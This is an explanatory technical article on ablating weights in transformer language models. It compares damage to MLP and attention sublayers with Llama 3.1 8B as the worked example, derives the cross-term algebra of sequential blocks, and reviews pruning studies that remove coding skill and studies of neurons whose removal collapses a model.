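# Ablating MLP Weights or All Weights in Transformer Language Models: Isolating Skills and the Effect of Attention Damage on Fluency

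## The transformer block and how its weights are ablated

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its weights, which number in the billions in current models, store what it learns in training. Weight ablation means setting some of those weights, or some directions in weight space, to zero or another uninformative value and then measuring what the model can no longer do. Some researchers do this to find where the network stores a skill such as arithmetic, and others do it to remove dangerous skills or memorised text that is private or copyrighted.

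Most of a transformer's weights are in its attention sublayers and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayers, which many papers call feed-forward networks (FFNs). Some ablation methods change only MLP weights, while others may change any weight matrix. The choice often reflects an expectation that damaging MLPs removes knowledge, while damaging attention disrupts the fluency of the generated text. Testing this requires care because the two kinds of sublayer compute different things and differ greatly in size.

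### One block, step by step

A transformer turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that share the same layout but have their own weights. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta and the worked example here, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the sublayers so far. Each sublayer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream rather than overwriting it, although a later sublayer can cancel what an earlier one added. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

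The attention sublayer comes first in a Llama block. It consists of 32 heads that run side by side, and each head uses its own slice of the query and output matrices, Q and O, together with a slice of the key and value matrices, K and V. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used as an example. At the position of "downtown", a head works as follows:

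1. Q turns the vector at "downtown" into a query, and K turns the vector at every position up to and including "downtown" into a key.
2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width (128), gives each position a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. These proportions are the attention pattern.
3. V turns the vector at each position into a value, and the head averages the values in those proportions.
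4. O expands the average to 4,096 numbers, and the head adds them to the stream at "downtown".

Q and K therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while V and O determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads operate independently and that the sublayer's output is the sum of their contributions. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed attention pattern the sublayer is a linear map of its normalised inputs, which limits what a head can compute. The sublayer selects and combines information already in the context.

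The MLP sublayer has no such restriction, but it sees only one position. In the original transformer it had two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated versions with three matrices, found that several of them predicted missing text better, and offered no explanation of why. Llama uses the variant known as SwiGLU. With G, U and D for the gate, up and down matrices and x for the input vector, it computes

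MLP(x) = D [ swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux ]

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, which stays close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for strongly positive z. The gate and up matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The gate's output, after swish, scales the up matrix's output entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096 numbers for the stream. Each of the 14,336 intermediate entries is a neuron. A neuron's column in the down matrix is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to how active it is.

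That formula uses the vector from only one position, so an MLP cannot carry information about Seattle from "Needle" to "downtown", where the model has to produce the next word. Only attention can move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a model that has no blocks, which can predict each token only from the one directly before it. Attention's role in moving information is the best reason to expect attention damage to ruin text, though it applies in full only when the damage reaches every block. The two sublayers also interact, since the MLP in a Llama block reads the stream after attention has added its output. Not all families use this order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, note that the Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models run them in sequence.

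### The idea that MLPs store and attention routes

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that the first MLP matrix holds keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and the second holds values, each of which raises the probability of certain next tokens. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-block model trained on Wikipedia text and had graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, from passages ending in "substitutes" to passages about television shows. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) credits Dai and colleagues (2022) with the larger claim that MLPs store facts, such as the capital of Canada, as well as patterns. Also in 2022, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters,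 on 1,000 factual statements. They scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored single internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of the subject, restoring an MLP output raised the probability of the answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They hypothesized that MLPs in the middle blocks recall facts about a subject and that attention in later blocks copies those facts to where they are needed.

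Later work suggests this finding may be less general. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on more model families. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B showed the same concentration in early MLPs, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention sublayers contributed more. One of the paper's methods, which re-corrupts a sublayer's output instead of zeroing it, did not show the larger attention contribution, so the result depends on the intervention. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-block model in which the token vectors held the facts and the MLP only selected the relevant one. The same MLP, with its weights frozen, worked on entirely new facts. This is a toy setting, but it shows that an MLP can be necessary for recall without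 storing the facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists storage in MLPs and storage in attention as rival hypotheses.

### What an ablation deletes

An MLP-only ablation is allowed to change only MLP matrices, while an all-layer ablation can change both attention and MLP matrices. "All-layer" refers to the kinds of sublayer, not the number of blocks, so an all-layer ablation can be limited to one block and an MLP-only ablation can cover all 32. The term is easy to misread because the literature uses "layer" in both senses: Lad and colleagues use it for a whole block, whereas Elhage and colleagues refer to the attention layer and the MLP layer inside a block. The MLP-only and all-layer labels describe which weights a method is allowed to change, so an all-layer method may still end up changing mostly MLP weights.

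Methods differ as well in the unit they delete.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed individual weights in one of the seven matrices in one block, each with a fixed probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They did not scale up the remaining weights to compensate, because the aim was to damage the model.

When 100 per cent of a matrix is ablated, the effect follows from the formulas above. If V or O is zero, the attention sublayer adds nothing. If Q or K is zero, every score is zero, so each head attends equally to all positions so far and still adds an average of their values. In an MLP without bias terms, as in Llama, zeroing the gate, up or down matrix makes the whole output zero, so all three deletions have the same effect.

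**Neurons.** In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) removed an MLP neuron by setting its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to zero. In a gated MLP, this means one row each of the gate and up matrices and one column of the down matrix. They treated attention similarly, defining an attention "neuron" as one row of V and the matching column of O. This method needs adapting for Llama 3.1 8B, where four heads share each set of keys and values, so deleting a row of V affects all four.

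An attention sublayer sums the contributions of its heads, so deleting one head's slice of the output matrix O removes that head's contribution and leaves the other 31 unchanged.

A weight matrix W maps input vectors to output vectors. An experimenter can delete its response to one input direction, given by a unit vector u, by replacing W with W − (Wu)uᵀ. The new matrix sends u to zero and gives the same output as W for any input perpendicular to u. Nearly every entry of W may change a little, but few or none become zero. The percentage of zeroed weights therefore doesn't measure the size of such an edit, and the number of directions removed is more informative. Meng and colleagues used the same kind of rank-one change to insert facts into an MLP's output matrix.

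Lad and colleagues removed entire blocks from models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in separate runs removed only the attention or only the MLP from a block. The residual stream passes unchanged through the point where a component was removed.

All of these alter the model itself, so the damage applies to every token of every prompt. Activation ablation instead overwrites an intermediate result while the model runs and can target a single position. Choe and colleagues, for instance, zeroed sublayer outputs in five consecutive blocks, but only at the last token of the subject. They were testing where a fact passes through the model in a single run, and a sublayer that matters there may matter just as much for unrelated text. Zeroing a component's output at every position has the same effect as ablating its weights. For an attention sublayer, it is the same as zeroing O. Some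 experimenters insert an average value instead of zero.

### Equal percentages, unequal numbers

A model's configuration determines the sizes of its matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the family, gives the 8B model a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the same values for Llama 3.1 8B, along with a head width of 128 and no bias terms. K and V are therefore only 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide.

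| Matrix | Input width | Output width | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| K | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| V | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| O | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| **Attention, total** | | | **41,943,040** |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| **MLP, total** | | | **176,160,768** |

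Multiplying the sum by the 32 blocks and adding the two vocabulary matrices (128,256 tokens by 4,096 each) gives 8.03 billion parameters, which matches the total in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP holds about 81 per cent of a block's weights and attention holds 19 per cent, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. Geva and colleagues put the ratio at 2 to 1 for the classic design, in which attention has 4d² weights and the MLP has 8d², where d is the width of the stream. Llama's shared keys and values reduce attention to 2.5d² weights, and its three wide MLP matrices have 10.5d² in total.

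Deleting 10 per cent of each sublayer in a block therefore removes 4.2 million attention weights but 17.6 million MLP weights. Deleting about 24 per cent of the MLP removes as many weights as deleting the entire attention sublayer. An all-layer ablation that zeroes 5 per cent of the block at random removes 10.9 million weights, 8.8 million of them from the MLP, so it mostly damages the MLP.

The size gap between single matrices can be wider. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that Roll and colleagues lesioned, the gate matrix is 16 times the size of K, and a quarter of it is as large as the whole of Q. When they compare attention and the MLP at 25 per cent severity, they match the fraction of each matrix removed, not the number of weights removed.

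Ablating the same number of weights in each sublayer would not show which is more fragile either. A block's 42 million attention weights move all the information that passes between positions in that block, and a single slice of K helps set the attention patterns of four heads. Ablating a weight in K can therefore do a different amount of damage than ablating one in the gate matrix. A finding that one kind of sublayer is more fragile than the other applies only to the quantity that the study held equal.

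### Measuring the damage

An ablation that destroys a skill along with everything else reveals little about that skill. Researchers therefore compare a target task, which the ablation is meant to destroy, with retained tasks, which it should leave intact. Selectivity is the drop in the target score minus the drop in the retained score. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on arithmetic, the target task, and 70 per cent on general questions, the retained task. If one ablation lowers these scores to 15 and 65, its selectivity is 45 − 5 = 40 points. If another lowers them to 5 and 30, it harms arithmetic more, but its selectivity is only 55 − 40 = 15 points.

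Pochinkov and Schoots measure selectivity as the difference between two drops in accuracy, and report the largest difference found at any of 50 pruning steps. This partly avoids the problem of unequal percentages, because it compares the best result from attention pruning with the best from MLP pruning. However, those two results may come from models that have lost very different shares of their neurons.

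Accuracy in that calculation can be measured in several ways. Pochinkov and Schoots count how often the model's top guess for the next token in an existing text is right. Prediction loss, which uses more of the model's output, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Adding a constant to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor. An increase of 0.69 nats doubles it, and the 0.47-nat difference between two of the models of Ndubuaku and colleagues means that one has a perplexity about 60 per cent higher than the other.

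Loss and top-guess accuracy only test how well the model continues text that somebody else wrote. If it mispredicts one token, the next prediction still starts from the correct one. Multiple-choice accuracy requires even less writing ability, because the evaluator usually just compares the probabilities of the given answers. A damaged model can still rank the right answer first when it could not have written a sentence explaining it. Multiple-choice scores also have a floor at chance, which is 25 per cent with four options, and a model that scores at this level may have lost either its knowledge of the subject or its ability to handle the question format.

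In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. This can lead to loops and drift that next-token scores on existing text would not detect. Fluency, meaning well-formed, coherent text without loops, therefore has to be judged in free generation, although this takes more work to score. Roll and colleagues had each lesioned model answer 20 prompts with up to 80 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each answer for 21 symptoms adapted from clinical tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Earlier work had checked this scoring against human experts on 561 texts. The study's "fluency" category is narrower than fluency as defined here. It excludes repetition loops, the most obvious failure of a damaged language model, which are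 categorized as "other". A model could therefore show few fluency symptoms in their data and still repeat itself endlessly.

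## How damage spreads from attention and from MLPs

In a Llama block, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it. Deleting attention therefore also changes the MLP's output, but deleting the MLP does not affect attention in the same block. This is a reason to expect attention damage to do more harm, separate from attention's role in moving information. The asymmetry holds only within a sequential block, and the size of the effect varies.

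### The algebra of one block

Let x be the stream as it enters the block, A(x) the output of attention, and M the MLP together with the rescaling of its input. A sequential block computes

z = x + A(x), then y = z + M(z).

Without the MLP the output is z, so the loss is exactly M(z). Without attention the output is x + M(x), and the loss is

A(x) + [M(x + A(x)) − M(x)].

The bracketed part, called the cross term here, is the difference between the MLP's output with attention's contribution and its output without it.

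Suppose the stream is a single number, with x = 1 and A(x) = 1. Let M(z) = 2 max(0, z − 1.5), so the MLP adds nothing unless its input exceeds 1.5.

| Removed | Input to the MLP | MLP output | Block output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| MLP | 2 | none | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |

The losses from removing each sublayer alone sum to 3, but removing both loses only 2, because the MLP's output of 1 counts in both single losses. The loss attributed to each sublayer also depends on the order of removal. Deleting the MLP first gives a loss of 1 for each sublayer, while deleting attention first gives a loss of 2 for attention and 0 for the MLP.

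The cross term can also reduce the damage. If M(z) = −0.5 max(0, z − 1), the MLP cancels part of what attention adds. The intact output is 1.5 and the output without attention is 1, so the loss is 0.5 even though attention contributed 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect across blocks, where later MLPs counteracted an attention layer's contribution and did so less once that layer was removed. Later attention layers also made up for part of the loss, which is an example of self-repair.

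The size of the cross term in a real model depends partly on how much one attention output changes the MLP's input. *First Attentions Last* (2025) examined this in GPT-2 by omitting one block's attention output from the input to that block's MLP and measuring perplexity. A single attention output had limited impact on the MLP's input, since the residual stream already contained the outputs of all earlier attention sublayers. The first block has no earlier attention sublayers, and the paper identifies the first attentions as crucial.

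Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, found that attention outputs were much smaller than the residual stream in RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in masked words. They then trained versions of RoBERTa-large and BERT-large in which the MLP no longer receives its own block's attention output. Average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell only from 92.8 to 92.2 for RoBERTa-large and from 89.6 to 89.5 for BERT-large. But those models had three days of further training to adapt, and an ablated model usually has none. A small change in an MLP's input can also have a large effect if it switches neurons on or off.

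### Parallel blocks and later blocks

A parallel block computes y = x + A(x) + M(x). The MLP's input doesn't include A(x), so the cross term within the block is zero and removing attention subtracts exactly A(x) from the block's output. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) adopted this layout mainly for speed, citing a 15 per cent gain in throughput in an earlier system. *Pythia* (2023) followed, on the grounds that the layout trains more efficiently and does not harm performance. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes that GPT-J is parallel too. Lad and colleagues point out that the first MLP in a Pythia model depends only on the current token. Zeroing the first attention sublayer therefore leaves that MLP's output unchanged in Pythia but changes it in Llama, so comparisons of attention and MLP damage may give different results in the two models.

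The asymmetry is also confined to the block where the damage starts, because removing either sublayer changes the stream that later blocks receive. Suppose the block in the table feeds a second one whose attention adds nothing and whose MLP computes 2 max(0, y − 2.5). The intact output is now 4. Removing the first MLP lowers it to 2, a drop twice the size of what that MLP wrote to the stream. Removing the first attention sublayer lowers it to 1.

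Llama 3.1 8B has 64 sublayers. Removing the first attention sublayer changes the input to the other 63, and removing the first MLP changes the input to 62, so the number of affected sublayers is nearly the same. The contrast is sharper in the last block, where attention still has an MLP after it, but only the final rescaling and the vocabulary matrix follow the MLP.

*Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a head's direct effect, which is what its own output contributes to the final residual stream, from its indirect effect, which passes through other components. The cross term is therefore part of attention's indirect effect. For the heads in that paper, which continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect.

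### What each attention matrix does to the damage

Zeroing V or O removes A(x) and produces the loss derived above. Zeroing Q or K makes attention uniform, so the stream receives the wrong content instead of none. For example, a head at the fifth token might give 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.025 to each of the other four. If the favoured token has a value of 10 and the others have values of 0, the intact head outputs 9. With V zeroed it outputs 0, and with Q zeroed it outputs 2.

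At the thousandth token, uniform attention would shrink that contribution to 0.01. At the first token there is only one position to attend to, so zeroing Q or K changes nothing. The damage from Q and K therefore depends on how much text comes before the token. In real text the other values are not zero, so the average also brings in content that the head would otherwise have mostly excluded. Uniform attention still moves information. The hand-built network in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets* (2026) relies on this. Its queries all start at zero, and uniform attention gathers the complete input at every token.

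All this assumes that the matrix has no bias term. If Q has one and the experimenter zeroes only the weights, every token gets the same query, and the scores can still differ between positions.

Partial damage follows the same division. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) gives the formulas for a single column. Zeroing column k of V subtracts PVₖ from the head's output, where P is the attention pattern and Vₖ is the column of values. Zeroing column k of Q subtracts QₖKₖᵀ/√d from the scores before the softmax, where d is the head's width. If one position's score is far higher than the others, the attention pattern barely changes, but if two positions have nearly equal scores, the same change can reverse their order.

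*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) edited the Q and K matrices of selected attention heads in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, and tested how well the models' internal vectors separated the senses of ambiguous words. Averaged across layers, the edit reduced performance more than the same edit to comparison heads. In the larger model the effect was small, and it disappeared at the best-performing layer. Because Pythia's blocks are parallel, the cross term within a block cannot have caused any of this loss.

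### From one position to later ones

In the Space Needle prompt, MLP damage at "Needle" can reach "downtown" only through attention in a later block. It cannot reach earlier words because the causal mask, described in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), sets the attention scores of all future positions to minus infinity.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives how strongly one head passes such damage on. Suppose a small change δ in the head's input at an earlier position j. The head's output a at the later position then changes by

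pⱼ [ Kⱼ-independent part + Kⱼ-dependent part ] = pⱼ [ Vδ + (vⱼ − a)(q · Kδ)/√d ],

where pⱼ is the proportion of attention that position j receives, vⱼ is its value and q is the query at the later position. The term Vδ is altered content. The other term is altered attention, since a changed key attracts more or less of it. Both are multiplied by pⱼ, so a small change at a position that the head nearly ignores has almost no effect through that head.

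The formula is exact only for very small changes, and zeroing a sublayer is a large one. Khemais also derived an upper limit on the effect and checked it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model from Alibaba. The limit held at all 12 sites tested but was 12 to 111 times the measured effect. Multiplying such limits across many blocks could easily give a number too large to be useful.

Experimenters can separate the effects of altered content from those of altered attention. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a method called pattern-preserving ablation, in which they record every attention pattern in an intact run, then zero a head and force the model to use the recorded patterns, so that only the values in later heads can change. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from this method and ordinary ablation, which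 suggests that altered attention patterns added little in that case. A weight ablation can alter both content and attention patterns. In free generation, wrong tokens add to the damage, which may contribute to the text failures that Roll and colleagues recorded.

### The theory of conditional collapse

The cross term also appears in a theory that Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proposes for conditional skills, where a model has to process two kinds of input differently. The ablations delete a few directions from a weight matrix. The theory makes four assumptions:

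1. The skill enters the stream as a sum of terms αᵢ(x)vᵢ, where vᵢ is a fixed direction and αᵢ(x) is its strength on input x. Each term is a "carrier", in practice an attention head or an MLP.
2. The carriers occupy only a few directions. None of the theorems needs this.
3. Deleting some carriers leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.
4. A linear score decides between the two branches of the skill, one for positive scores and the other for negative scores.

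Two inputs can need the same answer but reach it through opposite branches, with scores of, say, 5 and −3. If an ablation lowers the first score by 4 and raises the second by 4, both become 1. The model then treats both inputs as the first kind and gets the second one wrong in a predictable way. Khemais calls this collapse, and proves that both scores end up equal to their original average if and only if the ablation shifts them by equal and opposite amounts and removes the whole difference between them.

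The theory also distinguishes ablation from activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one input's run into another's. Patching changes the score by the difference between the carrier's strengths on the two inputs, while ablation removes the carrier's strength on one input. Suppose an input has a score of −1, and several carriers each contribute −0.5 to it and 1 to the other input. Patching any one of them from the other input raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision, while deleting it raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged.

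The third assumption fails in a sequential block, and the theory gives the error exactly. Let h be the part of a head's output that the ablation removes, and let R keep whatever part of the MLP's output the ablation spares. The error in the block's output is

R [M(z − h) − M(z)].

If only the MLP is ablated, h is zero and so is the error. Ablating a head generally produces an error, whether or not MLP weights are ablated too. The exception is deleting the entire MLP, which makes R zero and removes the error. This matches the table above, where the intact outputs of 1 and 1 add up to the joint loss of 2, but removing attention alone also causes a loss of 2, which is more than attention's output of 1. For small h, the error is roughly proportional to h, with a remainder that grows no faster than h².

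### Tests on small networks

Khemais trained five networks, each with four blocks, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of ten tokens. Each input held three key-value pairs, a marker and a displayed token, and the network had to give the value for the right key. The displayed token was that key under marker A, but under marker B it was a substitute from a fixed permutation, which the network had to undo first. The main tests used three configurations per network: the strongest carrier alone, all carriers in the first block that had any, and all carriers in the network. One network had only two carriers and so only two configurations, which made 14 in total.

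Some ablations produced the predicted errors. In one network, removing a single head made it undo the permutation needlessly on 93 per cent of A inputs, but it still answered 96.3 per cent of B inputs correctly. Removing the same head together with its block's MLP reversed the failure. The network then took the displayed token at face value on 97.7 per cent of B inputs and got 99.7 per cent of A inputs right. Adding an MLP to an ablation can therefore change the kind of error as well as its size. The cross term may have contributed, but the larger ablation also shifted the two scores very asymmetrically, which the theory already allows to cause a reversal. In two of the other networks, neither kind of error exceeded 50 per cent in any of the main configurations.

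In the 14 configurations, the simple theory seemed to predict well when the interaction error was below about 6.8 logits (the model's raw scores) and poorly when it was above about 10, with no cases in between. Khemais then tested all 39 possible combinations of carriers. Seven fell inside the gap, and he withdrew his claim of a threshold. The theory's predictions still tended to be less accurate when the error was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In one network trained on a second task, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 combinations, after he loosened the criterion for what counts as a carrier.

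These tests do not confirm the difference between ablating an MLP alone and ablating a head alone. The measurement gives zero for any single MLP or head, because the rest of the network recomputes in both of the runs being compared. The result for the MLP comes from the algebra, which assumes only that attention runs first. That result does not rule out effects in later blocks. In the 18 combinations that spanned several blocks, Khemais found a median cross-block effect of 0.59 logits, about twice the median of 0.31 for effects that start within single blocks, and the two often partly cancelled.

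The networks are also much simpler than a language model. They have no final rescaling, which makes the linear score exact, and the tests count choices between short, fixed answers, so they don't measure fluency. Khemais looked for the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using sentences that require the model to work out which of two people received an object. Zeroing the components that mattered most reduced the score difference between paired inputs to between 17 and 40 per cent of its original size in four cases, but only to 76 per cent in the fifth. Three cases included both a head and an MLP, and in these the joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by 7 to 33 per cent of their combined size. In all three, the head and the MLP were in different blocks. The MLP came first in two of them, so the interaction in those two ran from MLP damage to later attention.

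## Pruning MLP neurons or attention neurons to remove coding skill

In a 2024 study, Pochinkov and Schoots compared the two sublayers by pruning either MLP neurons or attention neurons to remove coding skill from trained models. They tested OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, all released between 2019 and 2023. In three of the four families, pruning MLP neurons was clearly more selective than pruning attention neurons. However, experiments on newer models since 2025 have shown that deleting a few of the wrong MLP neurons can destroy the whole model.

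### How selective pruning chooses neurons

The method needs two samples of text, a forget set that represents the target task and a retain set that represents everything else. The experimenter runs the model on both and records how active each neuron is. In the main results, a neuron's importance I to a dataset is its average absolute activation, and its score is

Score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε),

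where ε is a small constant. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 3 on code and 2 on general text scores about 1.5, so it stays in the model longer although it is five times as active on code. The score compares activity only. It does not take into account what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the effect of deleting it has to be measured afterwards.

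Pochinkov and Schoots tried three other importance measures: how often the activation is above zero, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The choice of measure mattered little for OPT's MLP neurons but substantially for Galactica's. For attention, they recorded the values after each head had averaged them but before the output matrix O.

In each step, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons, then ran the damaged model on both datasets again and recalculated the scores to allow for self-repair. Each round of scoring used 100,000 next-token predictions. After 50 steps, no neurons were left.

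The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text. About 10 per cent of the Pile is code, so the researchers removed everything labelled as coming from GitHub, although some code probably remained. The forget set, called Code, was GitHub code in many programming languages. A third dataset, Python, contained only the Python part of Code.

### The two sublayers compared

The table gives the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on Code and the drop on the Pile at any point in the 50 steps.

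| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons | MLP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | −0.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 |

These are probably differences between relative drops, meaning percentages of the intact model's accuracy. The intact OPT-1.3B predicts 70.5 per cent of code tokens correctly, so a gap of 59.6 raw percentage points would leave it with almost no coding accuracy. That would be a greater loss than even the larger OPT-6.7B suffered at a comparable stage. Pruning damaged code much more than other text, but the damage to other text was not negligible. When OPT-6.7B lost 80 per cent of its code accuracy, it also lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy on the Pile. Milder pruning removed 5 per cent on the Pile and about 35 per cent on Code. Perplexity doubled on the Pile when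 it rose 64-fold on Code, which correspond to increases in log-perplexity of 0.69 and 4.16 nats.

The size of the MLP advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. Pochinkov and Schoots also used a more lenient measure, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses. After 20 steps, Galactica's MLP advantage on this measure was 30.6 points instead of 10.7, and OPT's was 28.0. OPT and Galactica have identical published values for MLP neurons (65.6) and for whole attention heads (15.1), possibly because of a copying error. In every model, deleting whole heads was less selective on this measure than deleting attention neurons, so selectivity depends on the unit deleted as well as the sublayer.

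In the classic design, the MLP has four times as many neurons as attention, and each neuron of either kind has the same number of weights, so pruning 2 per cent of each removes four times as many weights from the MLP. The attention runs tested removing information that heads carry. They did not prune Q and K, the matrices that determine where heads attend, so they provide no evidence about the effects of damaging those matrices.

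Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned both sublayers of OPT-1.3B together, removing 2 per cent of MLP neurons and 0.5 per cent of attention neurons per step. The result differed little from pruning the MLP alone. This is an all-layer ablation only in a restricted sense, because they fixed the share for each sublayer in advance instead of ranking all the neurons in one list and pruning by score.

The advantage may not hold for other skills. In the reverse task, which removed general text and kept code, some attention methods did worse than deleting neurons at random, and average absolute activation was no longer the best measure for the MLP.

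### Why the advantage disappears in Pythia

The tie in Pythia has two sources. Its MLP result is the lowest of the four models and its attention result is the highest.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains the difference. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of activations at each step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The developers of the other three models used a dropout rate of 10 per cent, while EleutherAI trained Pythia without it. Pochinkov and Schoots propose that dropout makes MLP neurons more specialised, and that applying it to attention neurons might have the same effect there. However, they had expected dropout to spread skills over more neurons and make the skills harder to separate. They formed the hypothesis after seeing the result and did not test it. It would also explain only Pythia's low MLP result, not its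 high attention result.

Another possible explanation is that Pythia's sublayers run in parallel. Pochinkov and Schoots do not discuss this; it is an inference from the algebra in the previous section. Parallel blocks lack the cross term, so damage to attention may spread less to MLP neurons that serve unrelated text, which could make attention pruning more selective in Pythia. The figures support this only weakly. Pythia's attention result is 4.9 points above Galactica's, but Galactica's is 13.3 points above OPT's, even though Galactica and OPT are both sequential.

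Pythia differs from the other models in both dropout and layout, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require four otherwise identical models, one for each combination of layout and dropout setting (with or without).

### Accuracy on existing text and generated text

None of these scores measures fluency. Pochinkov and Schoots examined generated text only in a smaller experiment on toxic comments. After they pruned 6.5 per cent of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic comments among 1,000 samples fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

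Removing 0.5 per cent of the neurons in each sublayer of Llama 2 7B barely changed its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which went from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent. After a second pruning step of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to zero, perplexity rose above 100,000 and the output was garbled. None of the output crossed the toxicity threshold, so the pruning would have looked successful if judged by toxicity alone.

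This did not happen when they pruned only attention neurons, and they concluded that the MLP neurons were probably responsible. That is the reverse of the expectation that attention damage breaks text while MLP damage removes knowledge. The finding is a side result from one model, but later work has found similar fragility in many others. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raises perplexity at least tenfold. In some models three were enough. Most of the critical neurons were in the MLP down matrices of the outer blocks. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after they silenced one such neuron, 0.46 after two, and 0.000005 after three.

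Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that the neurons behind the Llama 2 collapse had very large activations. The model rescales the residual stream before each sublayer, so removing one very large contribution can change the relative size of everything else. Qin and colleagues report ruling out a similar explanation for their own critical neurons, so the cause remains unclear.

Perplexity does not always reveal a collapse of this kind. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active on four types of prompt: general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. They call the ones a model cannot do without "keystone neurons". Silencing 126 of them in Qwen3-8B reduced its scores on all four types of task to zero, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, an increase of about 0.22 nats. The MMLU score of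 zero is far below chance, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers, which is a different failure from losing knowledge.

Keystone neurons occur in both sublayers, so these results do not show which sublayer was responsible. The results also do not depend on setting activations to zero. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of 90 keystone neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with their averages, all four scores still fell to zero.

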